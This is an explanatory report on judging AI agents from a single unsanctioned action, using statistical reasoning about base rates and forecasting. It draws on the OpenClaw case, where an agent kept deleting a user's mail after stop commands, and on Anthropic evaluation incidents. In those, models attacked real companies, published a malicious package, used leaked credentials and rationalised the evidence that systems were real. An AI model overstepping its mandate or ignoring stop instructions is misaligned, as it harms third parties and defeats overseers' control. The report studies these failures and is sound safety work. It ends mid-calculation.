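# What a single unsanctioned action by a deployed AI agent should imply

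## The question one unsanctioned action raises

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to run code, browse the web, send messages or change files over many steps, often with nobody watching each one. People use agents to write software, manage calendars and sort mail, and sometimes an agent does something nobody authorised. The developer, the user and sometimes a regulator then have to judge from that one event how likely it is to happen again and what would prevent it. They may repair, restrict or withdraw the agent, or leave it alone, depending on what they think caused the action.

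### The OpenClaw inbox case

A much-discussed example from ordinary use dates from February 2026, when Summer Yue was running OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a Mac mini. Yue was director of alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend) at Meta's superintelligence lab. Goldman reported in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (2026) that the agent had handled a small test inbox for weeks without trouble. Yue then pointed it at her real inbox, asked what it would archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to".

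The agent started deleting mail. Willison (2026), who reposted Yue's account on a weblog, describes her screenshot of the chat. Yue wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 p.m., "Stop don't do anything" a minute later and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept issuing deletion commands. She ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes by hand. By then the agent had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

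Yue blamed compaction, in which the software around a model replaces older text with a summary when the model's context window fills up. The context window is the limited amount of text a model can take in at once, and it has to hold the user's instructions, the model's own earlier steps and every email it opens. The real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and in the process, Yue wrote, the agent "lost my original instruction". That instruction had existed only in the chat. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* pointed out that a rule in the agent's separate memory file would have survived.

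This may have been a rare accident, since the agent had behaved well for weeks. If so, Yue should recover what mail she can and carry on. Her own explanation suggests a fault in the system around the model, which calls for a better summary or a tighter limit on what the agent can delete. A more worrying possibility is that the model is disposed to finish a clean-up job by whatever means it has, and that losing the instruction merely let this disposition show. In that case, a better summary would prevent only one of the ways it could show again.

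The stop messages make the last reading harder to dismiss. A lost instruction can explain the first deletion, but it can't by itself explain the deletions after 6:01, when Yue had already sent a new instruction, unless her messages didn't reach the model while it was busy. The screenshot doesn't show whether they did. Some evidence suggests that software played a part here too. OpenClaw catches certain stop phrases before the model has to interpret them, and its developers added "stop openclaw" to the list in version 2026.2.24, dated the day after Yue's post, according to OpenClaw's *Changelog* (2026).

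The deleted emails fit more than one explanation, and even the choice of verb commits a writer to one of them. Yue wrote that the agent "lost" her instruction. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, describes the agent as "ignoring a critical safety rule".

Yue's screenshot and replies provide little evidence for choosing between them. The richest evidence about causes so far comes from in-depth investigations of agents under test inside AI companies, a setting quite unlike Yue's. *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* (Newton, 2026) recounts how OpenAI investigated its agents' 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face and gave outside researchers access to information about it. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the attack began in a supposedly secure internal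 environment.

### Terms

An agent's *mandate* is what its user, operator or developer has authorised it to do. Yue's agent had a mandate to read mail and make suggestions, but it also had the technical means to delete mail. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the actions an agent can execute in a state $s$, $A_{exec}(s)$, from the actions it has authority for, $A_{auth}(s)$. The danger lies in actions that are in the first set but not the second.

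An *unsanctioned action* is any action outside the mandate, whether or not it does harm. This is broader than the usual notion of an incident, which *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) limits to events that directly or indirectly cause harm. If Yue's agent had deleted one piece of spam that she was going to delete anyway, the action would still have been unsanctioned, and it would have given much the same evidence about what the agent might do next.

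*Propensity* is the probability that a model takes a given kind of action in a given kind of situation. *Circumstance* is what the situation contributed to the action, such as a wrong setting, an impossible task, a lost instruction, or permissions wider than the job needs. The *base rate* is how often the action occurs per run in a stated set of runs. The set must be stated because the rate across small test inboxes may be of little use for estimating the rate across inboxes large enough to trigger compaction.

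### Every copy has the same weights

What Yue's agent did on a Mac mini is evidence about every other copy of the same version of the model. A model consists of its weights, the numbers set during training, and every copy of a given version has the same weights. A replacement agent built on that version would therefore have the same propensities. By contrast, when a careless employee deletes a manager's mail, the manager learns something about that employee but almost nothing about the rest of the staff, and dismissal removes the problem.

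Ezell and colleagues similarly argue that causes built into a system stay the same from one use to the next, so they can produce whole classes of incidents. In their example, an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, not any single user's settings, made the model excessively flattering.

Copies with the same weights can still act differently, because a model's output usually involves some randomness and each copy works from different instructions, files and permissions. Every uneventful run by any copy in a comparable situation is also some evidence that their shared propensity to take unsanctioned actions is low.

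The agent's apology looks different in this light. After the deletions it told Yue that it had written a hard rule into its memory to get explicit approval first, and added, "It won't happen again." Coming from an employee this might be worth something. Here it amounted to a new line in a file on one computer. The weights were as before, and so was every other installation. (Goldman, Windows Central and Tom's Hardware don't name the model that OpenClaw was running, so their readers can't even tell which other copies the evidence is about.)

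### Kelley's three tests

Deciding whether a person or a situation caused an act is a much older problem than AI. In 1967 the American social psychologist Harold Kelley proposed that people decide by looking at what the act varies with. Suppose a man shouts at a waiter. *Consistency* is high if he shouts at this waiter on every visit. *Distinctiveness* is high if he shouts only at this waiter, and not at shop assistants or bus drivers. *Consensus* is high if other customers shout at the waiter too. If the man shouts on every visit and at everybody, while other customers stay calm, the cause is probably the man. If all the customers shout at this waiter and the man shouts nowhere else, the cause is probably the waiter. An outburst that never recurs suggests that the cause was something about that particular evening.

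Kelley was describing how people reason, but the questions also help in deciding what evidence to collect. The psychologist Bertram Malle pointed out in 1999 that they don't separate intentional acts from unintentional ones. In the inbox case, they can therefore help locate the cause, but they don't settle whether "lost" or "ignored" is the right word.

**Consistency.** That Yue's agent did this only once in weeks of use is weak evidence for a passing circumstance, because the test inbox and the real one were different situations. A proper test would run the same agent on the same large inbox many times. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in simulation in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, a mailbox of 460 messages and nearly the same instruction as Yue's, let compaction happen once, and then told the agent to continue without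 ever approving a deletion. Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards it deleted mail in 30, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction.

That strongly supports Yue's explanation and counts heavily against the rare-accident explanation, at least for this model and set-up. It doesn't rule out the disposition explanation, though. When the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted mail in 13 of 100 sessions. In one it produced its own approval-like statement and went ahead; in another it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time. A missing instruction can't explain those 13 sessions, though a misleading summary may have contributed, since in at least one session compaction had recast the whole job as deleting promotional mail. The percentages are less precise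 than 100 sessions would suggest, because each set of 100 continued from only 20 distinct summaries.

**Distinctiveness** concerns whether the same model also oversteps in work unrelated to mail. Ying and colleagues ran five models through 16 kinds of simulated work, from mailbox sorting to procurement and database maintenance. They varied whether the agent's summary kept the limits on its authority and whether a forbidden action was technically possible. In the first six kinds of work, agents overstepped in 55% of runs when the summary omitted the limits and the action was possible, compared with 9% when the summary kept the limits. In the other ten, run under time pressure, the figures were 62% and zero. Agents placed binding orders, disabled accounts and changed live software without approval. The task most like Yue's stop messages was a software release that the agent should have halted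 on a signal. Agents published it anyway in 22.5% of runs across all conditions.

Whether this makes the behaviour distinctive depends on what counts as a situation. The overstepping occurs in nearly every type of work, which points towards the models as the cause. But when cases are grouped by whether the agent could still see its limits, the overstepping is concentrated in one condition, which points towards circumstance. Kelley's test has no rule for choosing between these groupings. The second is more useful for someone deciding what to fix, because it identifies something a developer can change.

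The effect of compaction also depends on the kind of rule. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, compared local rules, such as a ban on emailing outsiders or a spending limit, with norms that models tend to follow anyway, such as not revealing secret keys. Compaction raised violations of the local rules from 0% to 50% of simulated runs, but raised violations of the built-in norms by only six percentage points. Yue's instruction was a local rule, because a model would not learn from its training that this particular user wanted to be asked first.

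**Consensus.** All five of Ying's models overstepped when the limits were missing. Chen tested seven models and found that none broke a rule that was fully visible, but after compaction they broke rules in 30% of runs overall. When most models fail in a situation, the failure is relatively weak evidence against any one of them. However, the rates varied widely, from 30% to 92% among Ying's models in the ten-task study and from zero to 59% among Chen's.

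Much of what looked like restraint in that spread came from the quality of the models' summaries, so the spread is a poor ranking of their dispositions. Chen tested this by having one model write the summary and another act on it. GLM-5.1, which never broke a rule after compaction in the main experiment, did so in 53% of runs when it worked from a summary by DeepSeek's model, compared with 7% when it worked from its own. Each combination had only 15 runs, but the direction of the effect is clear enough.

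Yue's explanation is the best available on this evidence. The recreated situation repeatedly leads to deletions, and many models go wrong when limits are missing. A missing instruction can't explain some of the behavior, and how much it leaves unexplained seems to depend on the model and the set-up.

### A propensity is always a propensity in some situation

An unsanctioned action can be due to both the model and the situation, just as a glass can break both because it was fragile and because somebody dropped it. A propensity is a conditional probability, and the situation is the condition. Ying and colleagues write their overstepping rate this way, as $\Pr(\text{LoC} \mid P, D, O)$, the probability of "loss of control" given the pressure on the agent ($P$), the degradation of its limits ($D$) and the opportunity to overstep ($O$). A model therefore has no single propensity to delete mail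 that holds across all situations.

The base rate combines the two:

$$\text{base rate} = \sum_s w(s)\,p(s)$$

Here $w(s)$ is the share of runs in which situation $s$ arises, and $p(s)$ is the model's propensity in that situation. In Wang's experiment, $p$ was about 0 before compaction and about 0.3 after it, with the same model weights. If one session in ten reached compaction, such an agent would delete mail without approval in roughly 3% of sessions. Retraining the model to check before it deletes anything would lower that figure, but so would better summaries, which require no change to the model.

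Simulations can mislead about how often the dangerous situation arises in real use. In Wang's constructed test sessions, the summaries kept only 17% of users' standing instructions on average. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 44 real coding sessions and found that about 81% of 269 user constraints survived the next compaction. It also found that instructions about how to work and what not to do, which include requests to wait for approval, disappeared about six times as often as specifications of what to build.

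The boundary between a model and its surroundings also isn't always sharp. A model writes the summary, so a "lost instruction" may be a failing of that model but part of the circumstances of the model that relies on the summary, as in Chen's swap. Ezell and colleagues accept that the line can blur and advise analysts to choose whichever category best helps them find a fix. That is sensible for repairs, but it can let people evade responsibility. In *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (2026), Ahmed reported that Kate Crawford, a researcher at the University of Southern California, discussed Yue's case at a trade fair in March 2026 and complained of "accountability laundering", in which companies say that the algorithm did it. Blaming the settings can serve the same purpose. Yue gave the agent access to her real mail and called the episode a "rookie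 mistake". OpenClaw's developers supplied software that let the agent delete mail without a separate check. Either could have prevented the loss without changing the model.

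## How much one event can say about a rate

Whatever caused an unsanctioned action, the developer also wants to know how often to expect it. If all that is known is that the action happened in exactly one of $n$ runs, then $1/n$ is a reasonable estimate of the base rate. But a very wide range of rates fits the same facts, and in real cases even $n$ is hard to determine.

### One event, or none, in n runs

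If every run has the same small chance of the action, and no run affects another, the number of events follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. Write $\lambda$ for the expected number of events, which is $n$ times the base rate. The probability of exactly $k$ events is

$$P(k)=\frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!}$$

The exact 95% interval for $\lambda$ leaves out the values that would make a single event too surprising. At the low end, $\lambda$ is so small that one or more events would happen only 2.5% of the time. At the high end, it is so large that one event or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time:

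$$1-e^{-\lambda}=0.025 \;\Rightarrow\; \lambda\approx 0.025$$

$$e^{-\lambda}(1+\lambda)=0.025 \;\Rightarrow\; \lambda\approx 5.6$$

The top of this interval is about 220 times the bottom. If a company's agent has taken one unsanctioned action in 10,000 runs, the best estimate of the rate is 1 in 10,000, but the interval runs from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. The chance of seeing the action again in the next 10,000 runs is 2.5% at the low end of that interval and nearly 100% at the high end.

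More events narrow the range quickly. In the US CDC's tables for small death counts, the limits for 50 deaths are only 26% below and 32% above the observed number.

With no events, the best estimate of the rate is zero, which isn't believable, so an upper limit is more useful. We can set that limit using the $\lambda$ at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time. Solving $e^{-\lambda}=0.05$ gives $\lambda\approx3$, so the upper limit on the base rate is about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. For the imaginary company, 10,000 clean runs would have put the upper limit at about 1 in 3,300.

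Drug regulators use the rule when a side effect that nobody had in the trials is reported after the drug goes on sale, a situation many AI developers would recognise. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, under regulatory guidance companies should base the frequency on the label on $3/n$ from the trials, not on the rate of spontaneous reports. The label can therefore overstate how common the side effect is, since $3/n$ is an upper bound and the trials may have been small.

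Even a low upper limit on the rate per run allows many events in a large deployment. If 10,000 tests with no events cannot rule out a rate of 3 in 10,000, they cannot rule out 300 events in a deployment of a million runs. For agents under test, *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) distinguishes a record of no events, which covers single attempts from prepared starting points, from a deployment, which consists of many attempts.

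Clean tests provide little evidence about whether an agent very rarely misbehaves or never does. If the true rate were 1 in 10 million, 10,000 tests would all come back clean 99.9% of the time, compared with 100% for an agent that never misbehaves. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that for any fixed limit on the number of trials, there is a harm rate below which a zero result can't be informative. One real event can therefore outweigh a long clean test record, if the number of runs it came from is known.

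### The same event with a different exposure

*Exposure* is the number of runs in which the action could have happened and somebody would have noticed it. A Bayesian calculation, which starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis and updates it on the evidence, shows how much the rate we infer from one event depends on exposure.

Take two invented hypotheses about an agent. If the action is "common", it happens in 1 run in 10,000. If it is "rare", it happens in 1 run in 10 million. Past experience makes the developer fairly confident that it is rare, so "common" gets a prior of 1% and "rare" gets 99%. Then the action happens once. The odds after the event are the prior odds multiplied by how much better "common" predicted it:

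$$\frac{P(\text{common}\mid 1\text{ event})}{P(\text{rare}\mid 1\text{ event})}=\frac{0.01}{0.99}\times\frac{\lambda_c e^{-\lambda_c}}{\lambda_r e^{-\lambda_r}}$$

Suppose there were 10,000 runs. Under "common" the expected count is $\lambda_c=1$, and the probability of exactly one event is about 0.37. Under "rare" the expected count is $\lambda_r=0.001$, and the probability is about 0.001. Exactly one event is 368 times as likely under "common" as under "rare". Multiplying this ratio by prior odds of 1 to 99 gives posterior odds of 3.7 to 1, so the probability of "common" rises from 1% to about 79%.

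Now suppose the exposure was a million runs. Under the "common" hypothesis, the expected number of events is 100, and the probability of exactly one is about $4\times10^{-42}$. Under the "rare" hypothesis, the expected number is 0.1, and the probability of exactly one is about 0.09. The same event, with the same transcript and damage, now all but rules out "common" because about 99 other expected events didn't happen.

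With these numbers, the probability of "common" falls to one half at an exposure of about 23,000 runs and returns to its initial 1% at about 69,000. Beyond that, learning of one event together with its exposure should make the developer *less* worried than before.

The prior matters too. At an exposure of 10,000 runs, a prior of 0.1% for "common" would give a posterior of 27%, and a prior of 10% would give 98%. Using only two hypotheses is also a simplification. After one event in a million runs, a rate of 1 in a million fits better than either of them. A real analysis would spread the prior over a range of rates.

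### Why the simple count is usually wrong

If people notice only a fraction $d$ of unsanctioned actions, $n$ runs count as only $nd$ runs, and the estimated rate becomes $1/(nd)$. If the imaginary company has a 10% chance of catching each action, its one event in 10,000 runs gives an estimated rate of 1 in 1,000, and both ends of the interval rise tenfold. In the Bayesian example, the probability of "common" would rise from 79% to 90%.

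Medicine has long had this problem. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads that a drug had no serious side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they followed, and for how long. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* suggests allowing for under-reporting by repeating a calculation with the number of observed cases multiplied by up to ten. An AI developer who doesn't know $d$ could do the same and see whether the decision changes.

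In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study of ChatGPT conversations, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 responses and found none. By the rule of three, they could have put an upper limit of about 1 in 233,000 on the rate of any one kind. They claimed a looser limit of about 1 in 35,000, because they assumed that their automated audit would reliably find a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and because they allowed for up to ten such kinds. The looser limit is much more credible, though it still depends on an assumption about the audit's reliability.

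Selection can distort the estimate even more, usually in the other direction. If 1,000 companies each run the same agent 10,000 times, and the true rate is 1 in 10 million runs, there is a 63% chance that at least one company sees the action. A company that sees it and looks only at its own logs will estimate a rate of 1 in 10,000, which is a thousand times too high. If the other companies' runs were comparable, the estimate should be based on all 10 million. The problem is acute in the case of Yue's inbox, because her job at Meta probably helped make the story news, and nobody has counted the people who pointed OpenClaw at a large inbox without incident, or who lost mail and said nothing.

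A milder version arises when the developer starts the calculation because an event has just occurred, so that $n$ is the number of runs up to the first event. The exact interval for the expected count becomes 0.025 to 3.7. The Bayesian result stays the same, since the probability of the data changes by the same factor under both hypotheses.

People find some events by looking for them. Red-teamers try to provoke bad behaviour, so their success rate is weak evidence of how often it happens in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues report that GPT-5.1 produced harassing content 29.4% of the time on prompts that OpenAI had collected because they had caused misbehaviour before. In ordinary ChatGPT traffic the figure was about 0.07%, some 400 times lower. No fixed discount would correct for this, because four successive models produced no extremist content on the selected prompts, yet each produced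 a little in ordinary traffic.

A searcher who knows exactly how much the search raised the chance of an event can correct for this when estimating the event's rate, a method called *importance sampling*. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) made deliberately unsafe versions of open-weight chat models, sampled answers from them, and weighted each harmful answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the unsafe one. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But a red-teamer who tries one idea after another has no such weights, so an event found that way proves little about the rate except that it isn't zero.

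The formulas also assume that each run is a fresh trial. A hundred runs of one task are closer to a single trial, because whatever makes the task dangerous is there every time. Suppose a developer runs 100 tasks 100 times each without an event. If the runs are independent, the rule of three puts the rate below 3 in 10,000. If all runs of a task turn out the same way, there are really only 100 trials, and the limit is 3 in 100. For cases in between, survey statisticians use an effective sample size

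$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of runs per task and $\rho$ is the correlation between runs of the same task. Even a correlation of 0.1 would reduce these 10,000 runs to about 920.

Published test results often can't be corrected in this way, because developers count different things. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) looked at one selected result from each of several developers. OpenAI's result was for repeated runs of one task, Anthropic's was a count of tasks with 30 attempts at each, and the one for Google's Gemini was a count of challenges with 5 to 30 attempts at each. A "0%" reported without a denominator or a rounding rule is even harder to interpret, because it may not mean zero events.

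Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make the results of all test runs correlated. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* argues that if a model follows one policy whenever it infers that it is under test, any combination of tests can reveal only so much. Ten thousand more runs would mostly measure the same policy again.

Finally, several sightings may come from one fault. Suppose a bad update leads to 20 reports in a week. If we treat them as 20 independent events, we get a tight interval of about 12 to 31 expected events. But if we want to know how often the company ships a bad update, we have seen only one, and the interval is back to 0.025 to 5.6. A *compound Poisson* model represents faults and sightings separately, with faults arriving at random and each producing a random number of sightings. Which count to use depends on the decision.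 The 20 sightings measure the harm so far, but they predict next week's harm only if the fault is still there.

### Runs, circumstance and propensity

Even a perfectly corrected base rate still combines circumstance with propensity. For an action that needs one particular circumstance, the expected number of events has three factors:

$$\text{expected events}=N\times w\times p$$

$N$ is the number of runs. As before, $w$ is the share of runs in which the circumstance arises, and $p$ is the agent's propensity to take the unsanctioned action when it does. One event in 10,000 runs suggests that $w\times p$ is around 1 in 10,000, but it doesn't show what $w$ and $p$ are separately. Three hypothetical agents show why this matters. All have the same base rate in their current job, and the company is about to move them to a new job where the circumstance arises in half of all runs.

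| Circumstance arises in | Propensity in that circumstance | Expected events, 10,000 runs of present job | Expected events, 10,000 runs of new job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run in 2 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 run in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 | 50 |
| 1 run in 10,000 | Certain | 1 | 5,000 |

The single event fits all three agents equally well. A developer who sees "1 in 10,000" and approves the move could be right about one agent and wrong by a factor of 5,000 about another. Halving $w$ and halving $p$ help equally in the present job, but a fix that only makes the circumstance rarer in that job may do nothing in the new one.

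Separating the factors requires a different kind of evidence. The simulated compaction experiment isolated $p$ by deliberately creating the circumstance. Ordinary logs can supply $w$. Estimating $w$ is usually easier, because the circumstance must arise at least as often as the action, and runs in which it arose but nothing went wrong also count.

### Forecasting a large deployment from a small test

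In practice, an agent's propensity to take an unsanctioned action differs across countless circumstances, and a deployment will include some that no test did. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to estimate the risk from these untested circumstances before anything goes wrong. The researchers, mostly at Anthropic, used generated prompts rather than a live deployment.

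Their starting point is that a test with no failures still contains information. A single answer to a query either shows the bad behaviour or doesn't. The *elicitation probability*, the chance that a given query produces the behaviour, is a number that can be tiny without being zero. It is a propensity for one exact query, and the mix of queries plays the part of circumstance. If queries $1$ to $n$ have elicitation probabilities $p_1$ to $p_n$, the chance of at least one bad answer is

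$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

A few dangerous queries often contribute most of this risk, so the method concentrates on the highest values. It converts each probability to a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$, and takes the ten highest scores in the test. On this scale, extreme-value theory (the statistics of maxima) suggests that the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score should fall roughly in a straight line:

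$$\log S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b$$

The researchers fit $a$ and $b$ to those ten points and extend the line to the score that one query in $n$ should exceed, $\psi=-(\log n+b)/a$. Then they convert the score back to a probability.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the top 1 query in 100 has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$, and the top 1 in 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the straight line implies that it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries. The top 1 in 10,000 would then have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the top 1 in 100,000 about 1 in 60. The test would probably have contained no failures, but we should expect some in deployment.

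Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using up to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average miss was still a factor of about 50, so some of the other misses must have been much larger. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, missed by a factor of about 250 on average. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line.

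They also tested something closer to unsanctioned action by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere, under 100,000 different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model). The forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. A forecast is most useful when no tested prompt has yet made the misaligned answer the more likely one, and in those cases the errors were 0.14 and 0.18 respectively, a much smaller advantage. The researchers acknowledge that choosing an option on a questionnaire isn't the same as doing something with tools.

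Later work has found where the method breaks. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, point out that it needs the line to stay straight far beyond the data, and needs the test to include the kinds of input that will cause the worst failures. On real user prompts marked as toxic, it under-predicted the highest probability of an offensive opening word for all eleven models they tried. They also built a simulated grid in which an agent had to avoid traps. Only about 0.15% of layouts had many traps, so a test of 96 layouts usually contained none of these, while a deployment of 1,920 almost always contained at least one. (Their remedy is to retrain the model until the forecast becomes accurate, which cut the squared error 14-fold in the grid.)

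Yue's inbox fits this second failure well. If the danger begins with compaction, and a small test inbox never triggers compaction, then even the most extreme scores from weeks of small-inbox runs would not indicate the danger, and extrapolating from them would not have helped. A single run with a large inbox might have revealed it.

Jones and colleagues had mostly used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence as a stand-in for the chance of *any* harmful answer, which took a lot of computation to estimate. Angell and colleagues reduced that computation with importance sampling. By estimating risk on 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded harmful requests, they could reliably predict the worst cases in the other 70%. They also found that harmless-looking rewording could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one question about belittling people, a paraphrase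 raised that probability in Microsoft's Phi-4 model from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. So situations that look the same can carry very different risks, and an incident's exact wording may have contributed much of its probability. These were single-turn chats with fairly small models, and agents have many more details that can vary.

Williams and colleagues instead checked their forecasts against what happened after release. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted the misbehaviour. For behaviours whose rate changed by at least half, the forecasts got the direction right 92% of the time in the categories where a comparison was possible, against 54% for OpenAI's collection of difficult prompts. The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for using the browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched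 the web. The forecast rate was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of that error to differences between the simulated and real surroundings. This is a concern for forecasting how agents will behave, because their work consists largely of dealing with their surroundings.

Assuming no change in each rate from the previous model worked about as well overall. An earlier model's record is therefore a decent source for a Bayesian prior, at least until the new model gets new tools or new work. For very rare failures, though, simulation has the same limit as any other counting method. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a million simulated ones.

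### How bad the next one could be

A rate does not measure severity. The chance of an unsanctioned action with severity of at least $x$ is the base rate of unsanctioned actions multiplied by the probability that such an action, if it happens, is at least that severe. One event provides a single draw from the distribution of severity.

If the severity of later events comes from the same distribution as that of the first, the first has a 1 in 10 chance of being the worst of ten. A developer who expects nine more events should therefore be 90% confident that at least one will be worse than the first, whatever the shape of the distribution (ignoring ties). The argument is weaker if mild actions tend to go unnoticed, because the first action anyone notices is then likely to be worse than average.

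Estimating how much worse things could get means estimating the shape of the tail, which takes a great deal of data. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) tried to measure how heavy the tail of toxicity scores was for open-weight chat models. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts per condition, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to make its tail much heavier. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to a thirtieth of its size. Some tails also looked heavy only because the toxicity score can't go above 1, and this effect disappeared when Zhou rescaled the score. Zhou calculated that reliably detecting even a moderate difference in tail shape between two models would take about 1,570 extreme cases from each.

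Researchers can estimate the rate of a rare behaviour with fewer evaluations if they can score it automatically. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) find prompts that clear a modest severity threshold, search near those for prompts that clear a higher one, and so on, then multiply the conditional probabilities. Four stages at 1 in 10 each would give 1 in 10,000. With as few as 200 evaluations, they could estimate how often a model would produce extremely long answers. The estimates varied substantially with the model and with how they generated the prompts, and they warn against treating the estimates as rates in real use.

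The severity of an agent's action also depends on what the agent can reach. Yue lost hundreds of emails from her real inbox, but the same behaviour in her small test inbox would have done little harm even if the agent had deleted everything there. A developer can work out that part of the worst case from the agent's permissions, without waiting for a second event. For example, an agent that can only move mail to a recoverable folder can't destroy any of it, however likely it is to try.

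## What the transcript and the agent's own account can show

The transcript of a single event might separate an agent's propensity from its circumstances, which a count of events can't do. It contains every action, every result and usually the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. An investigator can also cut the transcript off at any point and ask the model what it thinks it is doing. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used this kind of evidence to explain a set of incidents, but revised its view of the cause within about six weeks.

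### Four exercises that reached real systems

All four incidents happened while Anthropic was testing models in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a contestant breaks into practice computers to find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access and that everything was a simulation, but they could reach the internet because of a mistake in the test set-up, which an outside firm had built. The prompts also didn't specify which systems were off limits, and the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that come with Anthropic's released products.

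Claude Opus 4.7 had to find a user's name in a fictional company's chat application. After a long series of failures, it came across a real company with almost the same name and attacked it instead. It downloaded user records and, in the run that Anthropic studied most closely, deleted a user's account. The model attacked this company in four runs.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, expecting its fictional target to install it. The package was online for less than an hour, but 15 real systems installed it. The model then used one security firm's leaked credentials to get into that firm's live database.

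An unreleased research model lost its target when the test environment automatically shut that machine down. It went looking for the target, reached the internet, and spent about 50,000 tokens (word fragments) reasoning about whether what it had found was real. It concluded it was inside a sealed replica of the internet and broke into an unrelated company's system. Much later, it recognised the company as real and stopped.

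The fourth incident, from January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally cut off its own target and tried to quit eight times, but the quit command didn't work because of another set-up mistake. In the meantime, it broke into an outside party's machine, collected more credentials and read one person's personal information.

### Two explanations from the same transcripts

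Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) appeared on July 30, a week after the company began its search, and covered the first three incidents. It called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment (the harness is the software around a model). According to the report, the models had "arguably reasonably" taken real systems for simulated ones, because the prompt had ruled out internet access and a capture-the-flag exercise is an instruction to attack.

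The evidence for that belief was what the models had written. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, because it didn't recognise the authorities that had issued the security certificates and because the systems gave the date as 2026. Anthropic added that Mythos 5 had fallen short of ideal behaviour whatever it believed. Anthropic was also somewhat encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped without prompting.

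In September 2026 Anthropic published a much longer assessment, which added the fourth incident and found two faults in the models themselves. One was *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence selectively, in ways that justify what it is doing. The other was *recklessness*, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could do harm. Anthropic said it should not have drawn such firm conclusions about the models' beliefs from their own statements alone.

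The set-up mistake was still a cause, since Anthropic thinks none of this would have happened without internet access, but it was no longer a sufficient explanation. The case in which the research model stopped also looked less encouraging. When researchers reran the model from that point, it usually carried on, so the original stop may have been luck.

In July, Anthropic treated the models' reasoning in the transcripts of the first three incidents as testimony about their beliefs. In September, it treated the reasoning in the same transcripts as part of the models' behavior, and compared it with what the same models would write in other conditions.

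### What Mythos 5 had in front of it

Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs from the incident one at a time, without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. The copies classified 79% as coming from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled only about 1% of the evidence as a sign of the real internet. It described 72% as part of the simulation and did not address whether the other 27% was real or simulated.

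So the model could recognise the evidence, but something about its situation stopped it from doing so. That doesn't yet prove bias, because the copies had a direct question to answer, while the model in the incident was busy with a task. More importantly, the model had read a prompt saying there was no internet, and the copies hadn't. A person with good reason to trust that prompt would also take a realistic web page for a fake, at least for a while.

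How long is "a while"? Suppose the prompt makes the model 99% sure that it is in a simulation, and each clue is only twice as likely to come from a real system as from a fake one. Ten independent clues would multiply the odds of "real" by $2^{10}=1{,}024$:

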